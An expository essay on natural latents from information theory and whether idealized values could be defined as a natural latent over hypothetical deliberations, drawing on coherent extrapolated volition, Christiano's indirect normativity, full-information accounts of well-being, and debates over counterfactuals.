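# Natural Latents over Hypothetical Deliberations: Defining and Testing an Idealized-Value Variable

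## Natural latents and idealized values

A natural latent is a variable that accounts for everything several quantities have in common and that an observer can work out from any one of them alone. (In statistics, a "latent" variable is one that a model uses to explain the observations but that is not itself observed.) The usual example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, two chunks some distance apart have molecules with different positions and speeds, but measuring either chunk gives almost exactly the same temperature. Someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about one chunk by examining the other. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) sets out the mathematics of such variables and proves that, where one exists, it is essentially unique.

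Idealized value comes from a different literature. Many philosophers hold that what is good for a person, or what she really values, depends less on what she happens to want today than on what she would endorse after long, well-informed reflection. Nobody carries out that reflection, but one can imagine it happening many times from the same starting point. She might read the books in a different order, argue with different people, or happen to have different thoughts. Her final views would presumably differ in many details. Could "what she would value on reflection" be what those views share, as the chunks of a gas share a temperature?

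A yes would be useful because her idealized values would then not depend on which of the imagined reflections one picked. But the analogy can't settle the question, because the definition of a natural latent is much stricter than "something they have in common". Stating that definition requires a little information theory.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), is the amount of uncertainty in X, measured in bits. It is the sum of −p·log₂ p over the possible values of X, where p is the probability of each value. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A flip that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right, and a flip of a two-headed coin has 0 bits.

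Suppose a fair coin lands behind a screen and a witness reports the result, getting it wrong one time in ten. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains about X after learning Y. If X is the coin and Y is the report, 0.47 of the original 1 bit remains. The other 0.53 bits are the mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), which is how much learning either variable reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.

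If we add a second witness who is just as unreliable and makes mistakes independently of the first, their reports match 82% of the time and have 0.32 bits of mutual information. But to someone who has seen the coin, one report gives no information about the other, because the reports are connected only through the coin. Conditional mutual information, I(X₁;X₂|Λ), measures how much X₁ and X₂ reveal about each other to someone who already knows Λ (lambda), and it is zero for the two reports given the coin.

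### Mediation and redundancy

The coin behind the screen meets one of the two conditions for a natural latent. It fully explains the connection between the reports, which is the condition called mediation. For two observed variables X₁ and X₂ and a latent Λ:

Mediation: I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε

The error ε is measured in bits, and at ε = 0 the variables are exactly independent given the latent. Wentworth and Lorell write the error as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the true distribution and one in which Λ explains all the dependence. With two observed variables, both forms give the same number.

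The coin does badly on the other condition, redundancy. An observer has to be able to recover the latent from each variable on its own:

Redundancy: H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

Each report alone leaves 0.47 bits of the coin's original 1 bit of uncertainty. If the witnesses never made mistakes, both errors would be zero and the coin would be a perfect natural latent over the reports.

A variable can easily meet either condition without the other. A constant is perfectly redundant over anything, since its value is known without evidence, but it explains nothing. X₁ itself is a perfect mediator, because once X₁ is known completely, X₂ provides no further information about it. The bias of a loaded die also mediates between its rolls, but one roll reveals little about the bias. The colour of a bicycle is visible in any small patch of a photograph of it, but the patches may also share other features,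 such as the lighting.

So a mediator must contain everything that the variables share even partially, while a redundant variable can contain only what they share completely. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), describes the two requirements in roughly this way, as ruling out too little information and too much. A natural latent exists only where a single variable can meet both requirements, as one does for the gas, or very nearly does.

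### Why a mediator determines any redundant variable

The central theorem connects the two conditions. Let Λ be any mediator between X₁ and X₂, with error ε_med, and let Λ′ be any variable that is redundant over them, with error ε_red. Then Λ nearly determines Λ′:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The earlier post describes the mediator as a pipe that is the only route for information between X₁ and X₂. A redundant variable is present at both ends, so it must have come through the pipe and can be found there. In the gas, for instance, an observer can tell from either chunk whether the temperature is above 50°C. Pressure and temperature together mediate between the chunks, and knowing them is also enough to tell whether the temperature is above 50°C. The theorem also covers mediators that contain unneeded information, such as the complete molecular state of one chunk, or the pressure and temperature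 plus the result of an unrelated die roll.

The bound takes only a few lines to derive. The uncertainty in Λ′ given Λ splits into what X₂ could resolve and what it could not:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₂,Λ)

Since X₂ alone nearly determines Λ′, the entropy on the right is at most ε_red. As for I(Λ′;X₂|Λ), it cannot exceed the information that Λ′ and X₁ *together* carry about X₂ given Λ, and that quantity splits again:

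I(Λ′,X₁;X₂|Λ) = I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₂|X₁,Λ)

Mediation limits I(X₁;X₂|Λ) to ε_med. X₁ nearly determines Λ′, so X₂ can add little information about it, and I(Λ′;X₂|X₁,Λ) is at most ε_red. The total bound is ε_med + 2ε_red.

Uniqueness follows at once. Suppose Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents over the same variables. Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant, so Λ determines Λ′. But Λ′ is also a mediator and Λ is also redundant, so Λ′ determines Λ. In the exact case they are the same variable under different labels, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, and in the approximate case each has only a few leftover bits of entropy given the other. (This relies on redundancy in the strict form above. A looser definition, which allows a latent to carry irrelevant noise, gives a weaker kind of uniqueness.)

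Wentworth and Lorell themselves apply the theorem to translation between agents. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, and Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator he uses. Only a natural latent gives her that guarantee. Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his mediator, so her latent has to be recoverable from each of them, which is the redundancy condition.

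Applied to values, this result would be attractive. Two people with quite different theories of what reflection reveals could still be certain they were tracking the same thing, provided that each theory accounted for all the dependence among the reflections and one of them used a natural latent. But the result depends heavily on Alice and Bob already agreeing in their predictions. They can take measurements to settle their predictions about a gas, but it is much less clear what would bring them to agree about reflections that nobody carries out.

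### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which for a coin is the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The two batches are X₁ and X₂. The flips are independent given the coin's bias, Λ, so Λ is an exact mediator and ε_med = 0. Let Λ′ be the median of the first batch. Carol can compute Λ′ with certainty from the first batch, but she can only infer it from the second, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty remaining on average over all possible outcomes.

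A rough calculation explains that number. A thousand flips determine the coin's bias to within about 0.03. If the bias is further than that from one half, both batches will almost certainly have the same median. If it is closer, the median is close to random and contributes about 1 bit. The chance that the bias is within 0.03 of one half is about 0.06, which gives roughly 0.06 bits.

With ε_red at 0.058, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The derivation counts the redundancy error once for each batch, but the first batch's error is zero here, so we can tighten the bound to 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave this improvement as an exercise.

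The median in this example is redundant but far from being a natural latent. Under Carol's prior, the two batches have nearly four bits of mutual information, of which the median can account for at most one. Two batches with the same median might have 510 heads each or 980 heads each, so someone who knew only the median would still learn a great deal about one batch from the other. Something similar could easily happen with reflections. If nearly all of a person's imagined reflections ended with her giving up meat, that verdict would be highly redundant, but it might explain very little of what the reflections have in common.

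The bias has the opposite weakness, because it explains all the dependence between batches but can't be recovered exactly from any one of them. Rounding it into bands makes it easier to recover from either batch but leaves some dependence unexplained within each band. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die, over two batches of 500 rolls, as an approximate natural latent, but they argue for this by intuition and don't compute an error for it.

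The example also depends on Carol's uncertainty. If she had known the bias from the start, she would have considered the batches independent, and a latent would have had nothing to explain.

### Why a natural latent need not exist

Many sets of variables have no natural latent worth the name. The exact case shows why. If Λ is redundant over X₁ and X₂, then some function of X₁ gives its value and some function of X₂ gives the same value:

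f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1

This is a deterministic constraint between the two variables, meaning that they always match in some respect. Mediation then requires that they be independent given the matching value. Wentworth and Lorell note that the converse also holds: if two variables always match in some respect and are independent given the matching value, that value is an exact natural latent. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024), a less mathematical companion post, has an example that fits. Alice and Bob each draw a picture that contains the same message in green lines, and those lines are all that either picture reveals about the other. If they had also agreed to favour dark colours but didn't always do so, the example would no longer work, because the pictures would have a partial similarity that neither one reveals with certainty.

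Partial similarity of that sort is common. Two single flips of Carol's coin, rather than two batches, are an example. They are dependent, since heads on one raises the probability of heads on the other to two-thirds, but no variable is both a mediator between them and redundant. The first flip is a perfect mediator, but the second flip leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about it. A constant is perfectly redundant and has a mediation error of only 0.08 bits, but that is all the information the flips share. An error in bits means little without comparing it to the total information to be explained.

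*Natural Latents: The Math* points out that if every combination of the variables' values has nonzero probability, an exact natural latent can exist only when the variables are independent, and then it is trivial. Human reflection surely gives every combination some probability, because however settled a person's values are, there is a small chance that one reflection goes in a strange direction while another doesn't. The realistic hope is for an approximate natural latent, where the value recovered from different reflections is almost always the same and little dependence between the reflections remains once that value is known.

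More data in each variable helps, since two coin flips reveal too little about the coin's bias but two batches of a thousand reveal a lot. Grouping also improves the guarantees, because the proven error bounds grow with the number of variables. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend treating 1,000 die rolls as two halves of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate observations. Two batches of reflections could likewise succeed where two single reflections fail. However, a batch reveals tendencies. If a person's reflections would end half the time in one view and half the time in its opposite, two large batches will agree very well on the fifty-fifty split, but it would be odd to call that split her idealized view.

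A blurred average of the verdicts can work as the latent, but the exact average cannot. The earlier post considers the exact frequencies of the faces over all the rolls of a die. Someone who knows those frequencies and every roll except one can calculate the missing roll, so the rolls are dependent given the exact frequencies. The same would be true of a set of verdicts given their exact average. Blurring the average avoids this problem by removing the fine detail that depends on every roll.

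### Idealized values, and why nobody runs the deliberations

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, defines idealizing subjectivism as the view that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it (caring about it, endorsing it, intending it) after going through some idealization procedure. The "because" means that these idealized attitudes make the thing valuable to her, and are not just good evidence that it is. Much of the view's appeal is that it lets people be wrong about their own values. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot that aliens built, and he would stop caring in that way if he knew. In another, Betty is passionate about a cause mainly because she wants to impress a friend, and would reject the feeling if she saw where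 it came from.

Versions of the view differ on what the procedure should consist of. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a long tradition, from Mill through Sidgwick, Brandt, Rawls and Railton, that idealizes a person's information. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) summarizes Railton's version as the view that something is good for a person if a fully rational and fully informed version of her would want her actual self to desire it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a version for humanity as a whole, in which the goal of a future superintelligent AI would be what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. "Idealized value" can serve as the general term for what a person or group would endorse after reflection that is improved in some specified way.

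A deliberation run is one pass through a reflection procedure from a specified starting point, and its outcome is whatever an observer would record at the end. *Natural Latents over Hypothetical Deliberations* proposes treating the outcomes of many runs as X₁ and X₂, and idealized value as Λ.

Nobody can run these deliberations, for several reasons. Some would take far too long. Yudkowsky imagines a hunter-gatherer called Fred and asks what Fred would want the code of a safe AI to be. Even a successful crash course would take years before Fred could answer, and Yudkowsky expects that different possible Freds would reach different answers. Other deliberations need more than any human brain could supply. Carlsmith suspects that a being with full information would be closer to a god than to a well-read person, and he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite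 world he cannot understand at all. Other idealizations require conditions that no experimenter knows how to create, such as a mind without its biases or with arbitrary degrees of empathy. Sobel notes a common complaint against full-information accounts, that we could hardly know much about what such an idealized agent would want.

A physicist can measure one chunk of the gas and then another, but a person can go through even a modest deliberation, such as six months of reading and argument, only once. The deliberation changes her, so she can't go back and repeat it with the books in a different order. Redundancy and mediation are conditions on at least two outcomes, and she can supply only one.

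Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss any of this. Their examples are gases, coins, dice and Markov chains (processes that move at random from state to state), and their applications concern translation between agents and between scientific theories. The closest to an early proposal is a short forum post, *Reply To: "Take 4: One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them"*, with the epistemic status "Unconfident". The post defines "ideal values" as the part of human values that people would be happy, if fully informed, for powerful systems to optimise. It then offers the guess that the most natural related concept is "the minimal latents of ideal values". A minimal latent is a mediator that any other mediator determines, and natural latents also have this property. In the comments, the idea was recast as a minimal model of what different models of human values have in common.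 When a reader asked what anyone could use it for, the answer was that it would make an existentially safe target for optimisation. Nobody in the exchange argued for that claim or specified the observed variables over which the latent would be minimal, and without those variables neither condition can be checked.

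## Choosing which deliberations to imagine and what to record from them

"Long, well-informed reflection" describes many possible processes. Checking mediation or redundancy requires specifying which of them produce X₁ and X₂, and what counts as their outcome.

Suppose Dana, a well-paid engineer, gives 1% of her income to charity and wonders how much she ought to give. She could reflect on this for a weekend with two books. We can also imagine her reflecting for a thousand years with a perfect library and a hundred copies of herself to argue with. The two deliberations would very likely lead her to different figures.

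### The parts of a run

A run starts from a person in a particular state. Dana this morning and Dana ten years ago hold different views, and having just watched a film about famine might also change Dana's starting point. For some people, it is hard to choose a suitable starting state. Yudkowsky points out that the mind of a six-month-old baby contains no plan to become an adult, and he fears that extrapolating it purely on its own terms would produce a strange super-infant.

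The designer also has to choose what information and which helpers Dana gets. A persuasive tutor could bring every run round to the tutor's own opinion. The order of events can have a similar effect, because Dana might read the case for a demanding duty to strangers first and judge everything afterwards against it. If the designer uses the same order in every run, the runs may agree only because they all began with the same book. Varying the order rules out that explanation for any agreement that remains.

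The designer also has to decide when a run ends. It could end after a set time, when Dana says she has finished, or when her answer has stayed the same for a year. Under the last rule, a run may end just because Dana has stopped considering alternatives. Some runs might never settle, and discarding them would make her reflections look more unanimous than they are.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

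Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what a person would want if she understood her situation better. If Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, and the diamond is in box B, then Fred has decided on A but his volition is for B. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to everyone alive, and to much harder questions. The imagined people know more, think faster, and become more like the people they wish they were. They also grow up in each other's company, because someone who made all her decisions alone would become a different person.

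Yudkowsky's ideal, which he wants an AI to approximate, is to insert new knowledge into a person's mind, let her think for a year, and see what her opinion would be after fifty years of growing up. He doesn't claim that these are the right lengths of time, but he is more definite about order. The AI should find out which of a person's desires she would want to count before it works out what those desires imply. If people's wishes don't cohere, he would let the AI extrapolate further and try one other order of evaluation. If they still don't cohere, it should conclude that humankind doesn't want anything in the relevant sense. Any study of imagined deliberations could use a similar limit, because a designer free to try every order would probably find one that produced agreement by luck.

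He calls the unpredictability of one person's volition "spread". Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events that nobody can foresee. If many deliberations were run from the same starting point, spread would appear as disagreement between their outcomes. Spread could decrease if a person became who they wish to be. For example, a man torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might, if he were nicer, predictably move to Australia. Spread could also increase if he hasn't decided what kind of person he wants to be.

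Yudkowsky uses "coherence" to mean strong agreement between different people's volitions, a much looser requirement than redundancy. He imagines an AI predicting, with 99% confidence, that between 78% and 82% of people would accept some proposition, and he thinks that might be enough to act on. Suppose an observer knows that people would split 80 to 20 over whether someone like Dana must give 10%, but considers either side equally likely to be the majority. Learning one person's verdict would reduce the observer's uncertainty about the majority view from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. Two batches of a thousand people would each reveal the majority view almost perfectly, but one person in five would still reject it.

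The forum post *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes a 2016 version in which delegates representing billions of people negotiate and vote. The whole negotiation is a single run, so X₂ would have to be a second negotiation. Neither result would necessarily match what Dana herself would conclude.

### Indirect normativity

Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying a goal by describing a process that would work it out. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) offered a precise version. He doesn't think it adequately solves the problem of controlling AI, but he believes it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats.

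The definition starts from neuroimaging data about one person. It uses a brute-force search to find a model of her that explains the data, then places the modelled person in a simulated environment with unlimited computing power. She can make herself a pleasant place to work and fill it with copies of herself or simulated colleagues. The process ends by returning a number, which she can make depend on how the AI behaves, and the AI tries to maximize that number. The AI doesn't have to run any of this, only to reason about what the result would be.

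Christiano's proposal specifies the starting point and the equipment far more exactly than coherent extrapolated volition does, but it mostly lets the simulated person choose the helpers and the order and length of the deliberation. Another forum post, *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, objects that Christiano has formalized how to hand the problem safely to simulated people, who must then work out how to extrapolate values.

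Commenters on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, Christiano's forum post about the proposal, expected the deliberator's early choices to matter a lot, because she would be designing her surroundings from scratch and each decision would influence later ones. She might start by making an attractive companion and never get to the question. One commenter thought it far too hard for one person to keep her own values from drifting while organizing a whole society to help her. Christiano suggested that her values might also drift because anyone surrounded by apparently infinitely powerful computers would soon realize that she was in a hypothetical situation. She might then change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

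To look for a natural latent, the designer would also have to add some variation between runs, perhaps by scanning Dana on Monday and again on Friday, or by putting different random events into her simulated surroundings. A completely specified computation with no inputs has only one output, so without variation two runs would match perfectly, and an observer could learn nothing from the match about what was stable in Dana's values. The meaning of any agreement between the runs would depend on what the designer varied.

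### Full-information accounts

*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) builds up the philosophers' version in steps. The simplest view is that whatever Dana wants is good for her, but she may want a drug without knowing its long-term effects. So perhaps what is good for her is what she would want with full information about it. She would also need to know about the alternatives, understand what she learned, and know what each alternative would be like for her, which she might discover only by living it. The result is an adviser who has experienced every life open to Dana and makes no mistakes about how to achieve her ends.

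An adviser like that might have little in common with Dana. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer's informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems, but that has little bearing on what would make the labourer's own life good. Railton avoids this problem by recording what the informed self would want for the actual person, not what she would want for herself. Gwern's forum post *Against utilitarianism* describes an earlier version from a 1979 book by Brandt, who measured utility by how far a person's life satisfied the desires of her fully informed self. If informed Dana has come to love austerity, she might want to give away half her own income but want actual Dana to give 10%. Brandt's version and Railton's could therefore produce different data from the same run.

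Neither version specifies how a person reaches full information, and an example from Shemmer suggests that the route could matter even when the information is complete. A man's informed self goes through a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require, so in another run with the same information he might not convert. If this happened to Dana, one adviser might recommend a tithe to the church and another might not.

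Railton's version also needs a standard for the advice. An informed self who wants leisure for himself and hard work for the actual person may perversely want that person to suffer. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which the account is supposed to define. Shemmer instead requires that the advice be reasonable and that someone the actual person has good reason to trust could see its justification. He concludes that only one of four readings of Railton gives a coherent and determinate account, and that this reading clashes with ordinary intuitions about well-being.

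### Whether one adviser can know every life

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that the whole approach is unworkable. Gwern reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. Some facts about a life are available only to someone who lives it, so the adviser has to live each life herself. If she lives them one after another and remembers each, she brings knowledge to the later lives that their ordinary owners would lack, so she no longer experiences them as those owners would. If she forgets each life before starting the next, her judgements may contradict one another, and it is unclear how to combine them.

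In a review, Norlin (1995) explains a related argument that Connie Rosati made the same year. Someone who decides whether to spend her life attending closely to other people's feelings or ignoring them is also deciding which feelings she herself will be capable of, whereas choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change her tastes. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer either. Dana's question is partly like this, because twenty years of giving away half her income would probably change what she enjoyed.

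Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments depend on the word "full", and that Rosati might accept an account in which Dana knows everything she is capable of knowing. Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify people with their current motives, even though they may hold ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu answers in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that those ideals are themselves among a person's motives.

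Gwern thinks Sobel's dilemma assumes an adviser who never makes mistakes, a standard that hardly any method of moral judgement could meet. Gwern also reports two replies from academic theses. Stephen Campbell has the adviser compare lives in pairs and accepts a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa denies that one must adopt a life's viewpoint to evaluate it. These replies seem strong enough to save a modest version of the view, in which the adviser is well informed but sometimes wrong.

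A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend life A and others life B, the two lives are incomparable. This resembles the natural latents proposal, which does not need a single adviser who knows everything. One run could follow a version of Dana who gives generously for twenty years, and another could follow a version who lives much as she does now.

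But the redundancy condition raises the difficulty again in another form. Suppose Dana would discover that giving makes her happy only by living generously, and that this discovery would settle the question for her. If X₁ came from a generous life and X₂ from a life much like her present one, an observer could not infer the discovery from X₂, so the latent would exclude it, however important it was. Including both kinds of life in each batch would help an observer recover the discovery, but someone would still have to decide how much weight Dana should give it.

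### What X₁ and X₂ stand for

The choice of variables determines what kind of value a latent could be. Two runs by Dana might reveal what Dana values. Runs by Dana and her neighbour Ben might reveal values people have in common, and runs under different procedures might reveal values that don't depend on the procedure.

A toy version of the charity question makes these differences exact. Suppose human reflection either always leads people to accept a duty to give or never does. If it never does, every run ends at 0% of income. If it does, a cautious person ends at 1 or 5% and a generous person at 10 or 20%. Each procedure pushes everyone who goes through it towards the lower or the higher of their two figures. An observer knows these rules but not whether people accept the duty, whether each person is cautious or generous, or which way each procedure pushes, and treats each of these unknowns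 as an independent fair coin flip.

| X₁ and X₂ | The natural latent | Its entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Dana twice, same procedure | Dana's exact figure | 2 bits |
| Dana and Ben, same procedure | Whether people accept a duty and, if so, which way the procedure pushes | 1.5 bits |
| Dana twice, different procedures | Whether people accept a duty and, if so, whether Dana is generous | 1.5 bits |
| Dana and Ben, different procedures | Whether people accept a duty | 1 bit |

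All four are perfect natural latents, meaning they satisfy both conditions without error. For example, if Dana ends at 20% and Ben at 5% under the same procedure, an observer can tell from either figure that people accept a duty and that the procedure pushes upwards. An observer who already knows both facts learns nothing about Ben's generosity from Dana's.

The table shows how easily a procedure's effect could be mistaken for a value. When Dana goes through the same procedure twice and ends at 20% both times, the procedure's push from 10% to 20% looks like part of her character. Using two people removes her character but keeps the push. Only changing the procedure removes the push, and the procedures must really differ, since two reading lists by philosophers who all think distance is morally irrelevant might push in the same direction.

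Which pair to use depends on what one wants to know. Dana wants advice for herself, so a comparison with Ben would remove the information specific to her that she needs. Someone who wanted a standard for all of humanity might prefer to remove it. In practice, the effects of the person and the procedure would also blend. A run that ended at 5% might come from a generous person under a procedure that leads people to give less, or from a cautious person under one that leads them to give more. The observer couldn't tell which, so there might be no good natural latent.

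### What to record

The richest record of a run is free text, such as an essay in which Dana explains her conclusion, because it preserves her reasons and doubts. But two essays by Dana will also share her vocabulary and punctuation habits, and a latent over the essays has to account for those similarities too. The latent might reliably identify the author but reveal little about her values. Somebody has to reduce the text to its moral content first, which also requires judgement.

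Verdicts on a fixed list of questions are much easier to compare. But the designer writes the list before anyone has reflected, and Dana may reject a question once she has thought about it. She might decide that a percentage of income is the wrong measure and that what matters is whether she changes jobs. The list therefore needs a way to record that she rejected the question.

Dana could instead rank the five possible levels of giving. There are 120 possible orders, so a ranking can carry up to 6.9 bits, but it doesn't show how strongly she prefers one level to another. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, asks whether ideal advisers could still rank the same options differently, in which case their preferences would have to be combined. A natural latent doesn't help with that, because a compromise between Dana's ranking and Ben's generally can't be worked out from either ranking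 alone and so fails redundancy.

A utility function assigns a number to every option, so it records strength of preference too. Its scale is arbitrary, since doubling all the numbers or adding ten to each changes none of Dana's choices. Two runs could produce quite different numbers for identical preferences, so the designer has to put them on a common scale before comparing them. It also matters what the numbers apply to. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano leaves open whether a system that maximized the value of actions could replace one that maximized the value of whole worlds.

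Christiano's 2012 proposal uses a single number rather than a full utility function, and one commenter on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* doubted that a real number could express what was needed. A single number would also be a poor outcome for comparing runs, because two runs could return the same number for different reasons.

A coarse record can hide agreement between runs or make them seem to agree more than they do. Suppose that each of Dana's runs ends at 9% or 11%, at random. If the record shows only whether she should give at least 10%, two runs will match just half the time, although their figures are never more than two points apart. If it shows only whether she should give more than 5%, they will always match, but so would runs that ended at 6% and 45%. Leaving out an "undecided" option can do more damage. If most runs ended in doubt and the designer counted doubt as "no", the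 record would wrongly show that Dana had firmly refused in those runs.

Coarse recording can even produce a perfect natural latent where there was none. Suppose two runs always agree on whether Dana should give a little (1 or 5%) or a lot (10 or 20%), with each equally likely. Within each band, both figures are equally likely and the runs give the same one 80% of the time. The exact figures have 1.28 bits of mutual information. The band accounts for 1 bit, and the other 0.28 bits come from a partial similarity that no latent can capture exactly. If the designer records only the band, the band becomes a perfect natural latent, even though Dana's reflections haven't changed. Rounding can never increase the mutual information between two outcomes, but it can remove the part that kept a latent from being perfect.

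### A checklist before sampling

Before drawing any samples, a researcher should write down:

- who deliberates, the state they start from, and whether their ideals count as part of that state;
- what information and helpers they have, what opinions the helpers hold, and whether the order of events varies between runs;
- which changes to the person are acceptable, such as extra memory, greater intelligence or experience of other lives;
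- how long a run lasts, what ends it, and what happens to the data from runs that never settle;
- what differs between X₁ and X₂, what stays the same, and how many runs go into each batch;
- whether the outcome is what the informed person wants for herself or what she wants for her actual self;
- the exact questions and answer options, including "undecided" and "I reject the question", and the rules for summarizing text or rescaling numbers;
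- which fuller record to keep, so that others can check whether a latent survives finer recording;
- how many procedures and formats to try before concluding that there is no shared variable. Yudkowsky would let the programmers of an AI make about three attempts at defining what humanity wants, and he calls anyone who needs more incompetent.

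## Whether a deliberation that is never run has an outcome

Suppose a researcher has settled everything on that checklist for Dana. She will read certain books for six months, argue with certain people, and then answer whether she should give at least 10% of her income. A yes is "verdict A", and any other answer is "not-A". But Dana gets busy at work and never carries out the deliberation.

Mediation and redundancy are conditions on random variables, and a random variable needs a value in every possible case. For a coin flip, that value is the side the coin lands on. Dana never actually reaches a verdict, so the variable has to be the verdict she *would* have reached, and philosophers disagree about whether a phrase like that always refers to something.

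### Conditional excluded middle

Conditional excluded middle is the principle that a deliberation has an outcome even if it is never run. Applied to Dana, it states that either she would conclude A if she reflected, or she would conclude not-A if she reflected. Ordinary logic guarantees only that "she would conclude A if she reflected" is true or false, and the sentence could be false because nothing settles what she would conclude.

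Robert Stalnaker defended the principle in 1968 and David Lewis rejected it in 1973. Both judged claims about what would have happened by considering the possible worlds that meet the claim's condition and are otherwise closest to ours. Stalnaker held that one world is always closest, and in that world Dana reaches some particular verdict. Lewis allowed several worlds to tie for closest, and counted a claim as true only if the result holds in all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives an example that Lewis borrowed from Quine. If we suppose that the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, neither "Bizet would have been Italian" nor "Verdi would have been French" seems true.

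Stalnaker replied that our standard of resemblance is vague. On some ways of making it precise Bizet would have been Italian, and on others Verdi would have been French, but every way makes one of the two answers true. So "one or the other" is true, even though nothing determines which. (Philosophers call this technique supervaluation.)

The way people speak gives Stalnaker some support. Someone who denies that you would live if you ate a certain mushroom seems to be saying that you would die. Probability judgements also support him. Most people think there is a 50% probability that a fair coin nobody flipped would have landed heads if flipped, and a 50% probability that it would have landed tails. Both can't be true, so the probability that one or the other is true is 100%, which is hard to explain if sometimes neither is true.

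Lin (2024), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, sets out an argument from chance for Lewis's side. Suppose that Dana, if she reflected, would have a 70% chance of concluding A and a 30% chance of concluding not-A. Then she could conclude not-A. But it is absurd to hold that she would conclude A and also that she could fail to, so it is false that she would conclude A. By the same reasoning, her 70% chance of concluding A makes it false that she would conclude not-A. Stalnaker replies that words like "might" and "could" usually express uncertainty, so "she might have concluded not-A" means that, for all we know, she would have. That can be true even if she would in fact have concluded A.

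If reflection depends on chance events, then on Lewis's view "the verdict she would have reached" has no value and is not a random variable. On Stalnaker's view it always has a value, but that value may differ between ways of making resemblance precise. This is tolerable for a single run, because Stalnaker's followers can still call it 70% likely that she would conclude A. It is a bigger problem when comparing two runs, because if their verdicts match on one way of making resemblance precise and differ on another, it is indeterminate whether they agree.

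Even if brains are deterministic, a deliberation that is never run may not have a single outcome. "If Dana reflected for six months" covers an enormous number of physical histories with different starting conditions, and these could end in different verdicts even if each history makes its own verdict inevitable. Beckers (2025) proves a related result in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*. If there is a finest level at which to describe a system, the system can be deterministic at that level and probabilistic at a coarser one, with no realistic extra variable that would restore determinism at the coarser level. Beckers also points out that nobody has decided how concepts such as "being grateful" or "acting like an idiot" correspond to microscopic facts, and the same is surely true of "reflecting well".

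### Dawid's charge of fatalism and Pearl's reply

Statisticians have had much the same argument. Donald Rubin's framework for causal inference, which is standard in the health and social sciences, gives every patient a potential outcome for each treatment, which is the result she would show under that treatment whether or not she ever receives it. Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, objected that nobody can observe the outcome of a treatment the patient didn't get or check a statistician's assumptions about it, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions.

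Dawid also called the framework fatalistic, because it assumes a patient's response is settled before anyone decides how to treat her. In his slides *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is* (Dawid, 2020), he instead lets the response develop by chance after treatment. He told an interviewer in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023) that he doesn't regard the future as determined, particularly where his own actions may affect it.

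A simple example shows why checking is impossible. Suppose that half the people who take aspirin lose their headaches within an hour, and so do half the people who take nothing. Aspirin might make no difference to anyone, or it might cure half the population and stop the other half from recovering. No trial can separate these possibilities, because nobody both takes and doesn't take aspirin for the same headache. Beckers gives a general version, in which the same observed frequencies are compatible with a counterfactual probability of either 0 or 1.

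Deliberations raise the same problem. Suppose half of all people would accept A if they read the books in one order, and half would accept it if they read them in the reverse order. Each person's two verdicts might always match, or they might be independent. The frequencies are the same in both cases, but the redundancy is different.

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, conceded that it sounds "horridly fatalistic" to give a named person a predetermined response. He preferred to write the outcome as

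y = f(x, u)

where x is the treatment and u is everything else that might affect the response. That includes biological, psychological and spiritual factors, both before and after the treatment. The outcome then looks random only because nobody knows u.

This picture fits a headache reasonably well, since much of u exists whether or not the patient takes the pill. It fits Dana less well, because much of what would influence her, such as a friend's reaction to her half-formed opinion in the third month, would exist only if she reflected. Applying Pearl's formula to her requires a fact about what u would have been, which is the kind of fact in dispute.

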